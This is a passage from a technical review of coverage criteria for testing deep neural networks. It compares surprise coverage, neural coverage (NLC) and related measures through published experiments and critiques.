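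These objections apply only partly to neural networks. The maximum of 0.8 applies to a yes-or-no outcome, whereas Chen, Yan and colleagues measured a share of inputs. A fixed suite size is also more realistic here, because a team with the budget to label 1,000 inputs wants the best 1,000. Surprise coverage depends on suite size by simple arithmetic, so comparing suites of different sizes without adjustment would be misleading.

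The objection to random selection applies. A tester using surprise coverage would choose inputs to fill empty intervals, and evaluating that method doesn't require drawing all the suites at random. The direct test is to build one suite of 1,000 inputs this way and another at random, then compare the errors they reveal. Studies of test prioritisation have done something close to this, and in those studies sorting inputs by raw score usually found errors sooner than filling intervals did.

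However, counting errors may be a poor way to judge a measure of variety. If a network misclassifies 100 dark photographs for the same reason, a suite full of them has a high share of errors but reveals only one weakness. A more varied suite might contain 20 errors with ten different causes. To credit surprise coverage for finding more causes, a researcher would have to group the errors by cause, which is much harder than counting them.

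### Coverage and robustness

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined whether coverage is related to robustness, meaning how well a network withstands small deliberate changes to its inputs. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each one in three ways, and retrained it separately on each set of adversarial images, which gave them 100 networks in all. They measured the original test set's coverage on every network using eight criteria, including LSA and DSA. They measured robustness mainly with the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change to an image that can alter the prediction.

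On MNIST, no criterion correlated significantly and positively with robustness. On CIFAR-10, LSA, plain neuron coverage and two other criteria correlated negatively with the CLEVER score. Only strong activation coverage correlated positively, and the correlation was weak. Dong and colleagues also compared the changes that retraining produced, and found that larger increases in LSA or DSA coverage were not associated with larger gains in robustness.

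The first result is little help in deciding whether surprise coverage can be used to judge a test suite, because every network on a dataset had the same suite and the differences in coverage came from the networks. A high figure could mean that a network's scores were more spread out. Dong and colleagues also used the default settings from the original papers, but surprise coverage has no default bounds, and LSA scores from different networks are on different scales.

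The second result is more relevant because developers often hope a suite with higher coverage will also be better for retraining. Dong and colleagues pointed out that fixing a bug in a program removes that bug, whereas retraining can produce a rather different network with new weaknesses.

Their results also complicate the claim that surprise coverage agrees with other criteria. Across networks, LSA and DSA correlated with plain neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage but not with the two boundary criteria. This is nearly the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found, although Dong and colleagues describe the results as consistent. Kim and colleagues had found agreement with the boundary criteria and an exception for plain neuron coverage. Agreement between criteria probably depends on what the experiment varies. Kim and colleagues added inputs to the suite for one network, while Dong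 and colleagues changed the network and kept the suite.

Besides retraining, Yan and colleagues studied how coverage relates to model quality. According to Kim and colleagues' 2023 summary, robustness did not rise steadily with coverage. Yan and colleagues also found that generating images to raise coverage revealed fewer defects than attacking the network directly, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* replicated this result.

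That is a fair reason not to use coverage as a search method, since an attack, unlike coverage, follows the network's error directly. It is a weaker reason not to use coverage to judge a finished suite. Both studies are also mainly about neuron coverage.

### Variants and a common toolkit

Later researchers have changed both the score and the intervals. The literature that Guo and colleagues surveyed includes a variant based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many independent directions the points around an input spread out in, and another based on the top n intervals. Coverage still depends on suite size when the score is replaced, as long as each input has one score and that score fills one interval.

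The criteria are also difficult to use in practice because researchers usually publish each one as separate code with its own set-up. The *ADEPT* toolkit combines several of them. It stores activation traces so that a tester can score a second suite without running the training data through the network again, and it reports the time taken with the result. Users can name the layers to record or let the program choose them.

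This makes results easier to reproduce, but testers still have to choose the settings. The paper's table of representative settings lists the layers for LSA and DSA and the variance threshold for LSA, but not the bounds or the number of intervals. Anyone who publishes a surprise coverage figure should also report those and the size of the suite, because the percentage can't be interpreted without them.

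*ADEPT* doesn't test whether any of its measures work, but the tool would make such a test easier because it also calculates a mutation score. This score is the share of deliberately damaged copies of a network that a suite can tell apart from the original. A researcher could build many suites of the same size, some by filling intervals and some at random, and check whether those with higher surprise coverage detect more of the damaged copies.

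## Coverage criteria built on the distribution of activations in each layer

Surprise coverage scores each input separately and then counts the intervals that the scores fill. Two inputs on opposite sides of the training mean can have the same score and fill only one interval, even though their activation traces are very different. An alternative is to measure how widely all the traces of a test suite spread within each layer. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) proposed a criterion of this kind, neural coverage (NLC), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. Despite having a name similar to neuron coverage, NLC doesn't count neurons.

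### Eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues argued that the smallest unit worth measuring is a layer, because the neurons in a layer respond to an input together. They listed eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

1. It describes a neuron's output as a continuous number, without sorting it into sections.
2. It captures how neurons vary together.
3. It reflects how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
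4. It responds to density, so that traces in sparse regions count.
5. It can use the training data as a starting point.
6. A program can compute it with matrix operations, which run fast on modern hardware.
7. Adding an input takes a small, constant amount of work.
8. The tester has no settings to choose.

Yuan and colleagues judged NLC to be the only criterion that meets all eight requirements. This is weak evidence for NLC, since they wrote both the requirements and the criterion. They judged that surprise coverage partly meets the third requirement and fails the first, second and eighth. Failing the Mahalanobis version, MDSA, on the second seems harsh, because it accounts for how neurons vary together. They pointed out that MDSA computes its covariance matrix once, from the training data, whereas NLC keeps updating its matrix as test inputs arrive.

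### The formula and a two-neuron example

For a layer of m neurons, the tester computes the covariance matrix of the traces, adds up the absolute values of its entries, and divides by the number of entries:

NLC(layer) = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

The entries are the neurons' variances and the covariances between pairs, and the NLC of a network is the sum over its layers.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and suite B consists of suite A plus two more inputs:

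| Suite | Traces | Variances | Covariance | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1), (−2, −1) | 4 and 1 | 2 | (4 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.25 |
| B | (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) | 4 and 1 | 0 | (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25 |

Suite B reaches two more corners of the plane but has the lower NLC. The formula adds covariances to variances, so a suite scores higher when the neurons rise and fall together, even though the traces then lie along a line.

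Because new inputs can lower a variance, Yuan and colleagues update NLC only when its value would rise. A tester who starts with suite A and then adds the other two inputs therefore keeps a score of 2.25.

Inputs can arrive in batches. If N earlier traces have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and n new ones have mean μ₂ and covariance Σ₂, the combined covariance is

Σ = (NΣ₁ + nΣ₂)/(N + n) + Nn(μ₁ − μ₂)(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ/(N + n)²

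The first term is a weighted average of the two matrices, and the second adds the spread due to the distance between the two means. The program needs only the count, mean and covariance of the earlier traces, so it can discard the traces. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, NLC took 4.4 seconds, compared with 14.3 for MDSA coverage and 432.5 for DSA coverage.

In their experiments on classifiers, Yuan and colleagues started from the covariance of the training data and reported how much a test suite raised NLC. A suite therefore raises NLC only by widening the spread seen in training. In their two-neuron illustration, the entries of the covariance matrix initially add up to 13.2. A few traces in a sparse region raise the total to 13.4, a new cluster raises it to 14.6, and traces close to the majority leave it unchanged.

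However, NLC misses some sparse regions, such as the gap between two clusters. An input in that gap lowers the variance, so it does not increase NLC. The plain Mahalanobis distance has the same limitation.

### Ranking suites by variety

To test whether NLC measures variety, Yuan and colleagues compared real test sets with artificial ones that they assumed to be less varied. They took 100 test images and made copies with slight random noise, either as many as there were images in the test set or ten times as many. A good criterion, they reasoned, should rank the real test set first, the larger artificial set second and the smaller one last. These are the results for three CIFAR-10 networks. The figures for DSA coverage are numbers of newly filled intervals, each 0.1 wide:

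| Network | Criterion | 10,000 test images | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| ResNet50 | DSA coverage | 146 | 426 | 307 |
| VGG16 | NLC | 403.95 | 0.004 | 0 |
| VGG16 | DSA coverage | 253 | 4,983 | 565 |
| MobileNet-V2 | NLC | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| MobileNet-V2 | DSA coverage | 148 | 1,276 | 460 |

NLC ranked the test sets in the expected order every time, including on three ImageNet networks and a text classifier for film reviews. DSA coverage ranked 10,000 copies of 100 images above 10,000 different photographs. Yuan and colleagues concluded that surprise coverage responds to how much inputs differ from the training data, not to how diverse they are.

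That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is unfair to surprise coverage because it omits the upper bound. With intervals of 0.1, filling 146 of them requires DSA scores above 14, whereas the original experiments on surprise coverage used upper bounds between 2 and 3.2 for their own classifiers. The original definition would probably ignore most of the intervals that the noisy copies filled.

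They also tested BigGAN, a network that generates images of a requested class. For the CIFAR-10 version, NLC was 1,052 for 32,000 generated images. It fell to 776 with half the images of every class and 654 with a tenth. It fell further when there were fewer classes, to 281 with half the classes and 179 with a tenth. NLC therefore depends more on the number of classes than on the number of images, as they had hoped.

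Still, the drop from 1,052 to 776 is odd, because a random half of a large sample should have almost the same covariance as the whole. The update rule probably causes the drop, since a larger suite has more chances to raise NLC and nothing can lower it. If so, NLC also increases with the number of tests, though much less than interval counts do.

### Finding faults and guiding test generation

Yuan and colleagues then compared ordinary CIFAR-10 test images with adversarial ones, on the assumption that a suite full of errors should have higher coverage. As a control, they altered 1,000 test images with the same attacks but without changing the network's predictions. These harmless images should raise coverage less than the full test set does. The table shows the results for PGD attacks on test images:

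| Network | Criterion | Ordinary test images | Attacked images | 1,000 harmless images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | NLC | 1.0 | 8.6 | 0.20 |
| ResNet50 | DSA coverage | 146 | 590 | 463 |
| VGG16 | NLC | 403.9 | 1,584.4 | 48.35 |
| VGG16 | DSA coverage | 253 | 3,044 | 1,295 |
| MobileNet-V2 | NLC | 0.6 | 10.4 | 0.06 |
| MobileNet-V2 | DSA coverage | 148 | 2,808 | 427 |

Coverage was higher for the attacked images under both criteria, but 1,000 harmless images filled more DSA intervals than 10,000 ordinary ones. So altering images can raise DSA coverage even when it causes no errors. The effect depended on the attack, since harmless C&W images filled no new DSA intervals on two of the three networks and 52 on VGG16.

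The third experiment used coverage to guide the generation of new tests. A program picks an image from a pool, alters it at random, for example by rotating or blurring it, and keeps the result if the change is small enough and coverage rises. Kept images join the pool. Each run lasted for 10,000 rounds or six hours, whichever came first. These are the numbers of errors among the images kept for ResNet50:

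| Guidance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (random alteration) | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| LSA coverage | 73 of 93 | 7,246 of 10,000 |
| DSA coverage | 743 of 889 | 24 of 31 |
| MDSA coverage | 210 of 284 | – |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

NLC found by far the most errors, and the errors it found on ImageNet covered 732 classes, compared with 595 for random alteration. On CIFAR-10, though, 74% to 84% of the images kept by the surprise criteria were errors, not far below the 87% for NLC. The surprise criteria found fewer errors mainly because they kept fewer images. DSA coverage took so long to compute that the program tried only a few alterations in six hours.

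Yuan and colleagues also reported that surprise coverage leads to less natural images. They based this partly on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the FID was 351 for LSA coverage and 168 for NLC. But FID tends to be too high when computed from few images, and LSA coverage kept only 93. On ImageNet, where both criteria kept 10,000 images, the FID was 100.4 for LSA coverage and 98.9 for NLC.

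### The 2026 critical review

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) concluded that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion. Two of the five researchers, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped create surprise adequacy, so they were not neutral, but readers can check most of the paper's arguments with arithmetic.

They began with monotonicity, the principle that adding tests must never lower coverage. If two inputs give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs with activations of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite tests everything that the smaller one did.

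Updating NLC only when it rises prevents the fall but makes the result depend on the order of the inputs. If 10 and −10 come first, NLC stays at 100, but if 5 and −5 come first, it rises from 25 to only 62.5. The reviewers shuffled each test set 20 times to measure this effect. The lowest NLC was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.5% to 10.4% below on ImageNet. Variation of this size could hide a modest improvement to a test suite, but not the large differences between real and artificial test sets.

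The reviewers' most basic objection is that NLC sets no test requirements. Statement coverage comes with a list of statements, so a tester can see which ones are left. NLC has no such list and no maximum, so it can't give a percentage or a stopping point. Yuan and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They chose not to define a maximum because nobody can yet eliminate wrong predictions, and they advised developers to raise NLC as far as possible, which still doesn't tell them when to stop. The reviewers accepted that NLC could be useful for guiding test generators or comparing suites.

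They pointed out that surprise scores are unbounded too, and that surprise adequacy became a coverage criterion only when its creators set lower and upper bounds and divided the range into intervals, each of which is a requirement. Adding an input can't empty an interval, and the order of the inputs doesn't matter. This fixes the formal problem, but the tester still has to choose the bounds. NLC doesn't require that choice because it has no target. Kim and colleagues left open whether a criterion can be continuous, need no settings and still have a definite target.

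### Covariances and layers

The reviewers also criticised how NLC reduces a matrix to one number. Adding absolute values counts each covariance twice and can give matrices with different patterns the same total. In their example, two matrices both total 16, and each describes three neurons with a variance of 4. In the first matrix, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the other, only the first and third neurons vary together, with a covariance of 2.

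The reviewers suggested using the determinant, which reflects the volume that the traces occupy. The determinants of their two matrices are 56 and 48. In the earlier two-neuron example, the determinant is 0 for suite A and 4 for suite B, so the more varied suite ranks higher. The reviewers acknowledged that the determinant takes more computation and would leave the problems of order and stopping unsolved. They did not mention that it is 0 whenever a suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons, or when one neuron never varies. For a layer of 128 neurons, every suite of 100 inputs would score 0.

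Another problem with adding up the layers is that those with large activations dominate the total. In the reviewers' experiments, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total on every network. That layer probably outputs the class scores, since the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet versions of each image classifier differ by 990 neurons, the same as the difference in their number of classes.

If so, NLC mostly measures how widely the class scores vary. That could partly explain its success on ImageNet, where copies of 100 photographs can show at most 100 of the 1,000 classes. A tester could find the missing classes by listing the predicted ones. The reviewers recommended reporting each layer separately, or normalising the layers before adding them.

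### The disputed ground truth

Yuan and colleagues judged criteria by whether they ranked test suites in an order fixed in advance. The reviewers called this design ad hoc and argued that coverage, diversity and the ability to reveal faults are three different things. A suite of only adversarial images may reveal many errors and still leave most ordinary cases untested, so a criterion need not give it higher coverage than a normal test set.

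This argument is convincing, but the reviewers' counterexamples are weaker. To challenge the assumption that harmless altered images make a worse suite, they used 101 deliberately damaged versions of a CIFAR-10 network. The harmless altered images detected 46 of them, only two more than the ordinary test images. The reviewers also seem to have altered the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues had altered only 1,000 of its 10,000 images and based their expected order partly on that difference in size.

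To measure diversity, the reviewers compared average histograms of neuron activations. Noisy copies of 100 well-chosen images had almost the same histogram as the full test set, with a divergence of 0.00008, compared with 0.011 when all 100 came from a single cluster. But this doesn't show that the copies are as varied as the full set, because any representative sample will have a similar average, just as 100 randomly chosen people can have nearly the same average height as their whole city.

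The reviewers did not have this complaint about the test generation experiment, which they called properly designed. It is therefore the best evidence for NLC, but it supports using NLC to guide test generation more than to measure whether a suite is complete.

### Input distribution coverage

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, measured variety with a separate model, a variational autoencoder, instead of the activations of the network under test. They trained it on the same data as that network. One half of the autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the other half rebuilds the image from the list. For simple 4,096-pixel drawings of shapes, six numbers were enough. Five corresponded to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, and the sixth carried no information.

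The coverage calculation has four steps:

1. Discard test inputs that an out-of-distribution detector considers unrealistic.
2. Compress the remaining inputs and ignore any number that carries no information.
3. Divide the range of each remaining number into intervals.
4. Count the combinations of intervals that the suite covers, as a share of those that realistic inputs could produce.

Covering every full combination would be impractical, because ten numbers with five intervals each have 9,765,625 combinations. Testers therefore usually count smaller combinations, such as pairs. This example has only 1,125 possible pairs of intervals, and each input covers 45 of them, so a small suite can score well. In surprise coverage, by contrast, an input can fill only one interval.

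The training data determines both which inputs count as realistic and which features the test suite should combine. As *TEASMA* notes, criteria based on a network's own activations count unrealistic inputs toward coverage, while this one does not. The benefit depends on the detector, which may also reject rare but realistic inputs that a tester would want to keep.

Dola and colleagues found a positive correlation between a test suite's coverage and the number of its inputs that reveal faults. This is more direct evidence than most criteria have, but it doesn't cover the errors a suite misses. A suite's coverage is also the same for every network trained on the same data, so it can't show which of two such networks has more undiscovered errors.

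### Importance-driven coverage

Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, used the network's own activations, but only those of the most influential neurons in a layer. To find these neurons, they worked backwards from the network's output for each training input, giving each neuron in a layer a share of the output in proportion to its activation and the strength of its connections. They counted the neurons with the largest total shares over the training data as the most influential.

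The method then sorts each important neuron's training activations into clusters with k-means, and chooses the number of clusters automatically. Coverage is the share of cluster combinations, with one cluster from each neuron, that the test suite reaches. With two clusters per neuron, six neurons give 64 combinations and twelve give 4,096. All 84 neurons of one small layer would give about 2 × 10²⁵, so the tester has to choose how many neurons to include.

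The training data therefore determines which neurons and clusters the method uses, but the method assigns every test input to the nearest combination of clusters without measuring how far away it is. An activation far beyond anything in training counts the same as an ordinary one in the nearest cluster, so the method misses the kind of novelty that surprise adequacy was designed to detect.

To test whether coverage responds to meaningful changes, Gerasimou and colleagues added noise either to the pixels that most influenced the decision or to random pixels. For LeNet-4, a small digit classifier, coverage with six important neurons was 65.8% after they added the images with noise in influential pixels to the test set, and 64.2% after they added those with noise in random pixels. With ten neurons, the figures were 18.1% and 16.9%. The differences are in the expected direction but much smaller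 than the effect of changing the number of neurons. The researchers also report that adversarial images raise coverage, but that is not evidence that coverage predicts ordinary errors a test suite has missed.

### Deep boundary coverage

Deep boundary coverage is based on where the network changes its prediction. *ADEPT*, the toolkit that runs several adequacy measures, traces it to DeepBoundary, a 2022 method that describes a suite by how far its inputs are from the decision boundary. The toolkit uses bisection to locate the boundary between two classes. Bisection generally starts with one point on each side, checks the prediction halfway between them, and repeats on the half where the prediction changes. The tester sets the precision of the search and the number of boundary points to look for between each pair of classes.

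This measure scores an input relative to the network's own decision boundary, not the distribution of the training data. It should therefore detect ambiguous inputs, as softmax scores also do, but it could miss a novel input far from every boundary. *ADEPT* implements the measure but does not test whether it predicts errors.

### Testing the criteria on damaged networks

Kim and colleagues recommended comparing coverage criteria by how well they track a test suite's ability to detect faults, whether real or planted by researchers in copies of a network. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) does this with planted faults. It proposes a measure based on the regions that classes form around their centres in activation space, and compares it with DSA coverage by how strongly each correlates with the share of faulty copies that a suite detects.

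The researchers knew of little earlier work that had tested surprise coverage in this way, and they believed that surprise coverage had been studied only with adversarial images. However, Chen and colleagues had run experiments in 2020 on errors among ordinary inputs. Damaged copies let researchers count the faults a suite fails to detect, because they know how many they planted. The results apply to real errors only if the planted faults resemble the ones developers make.
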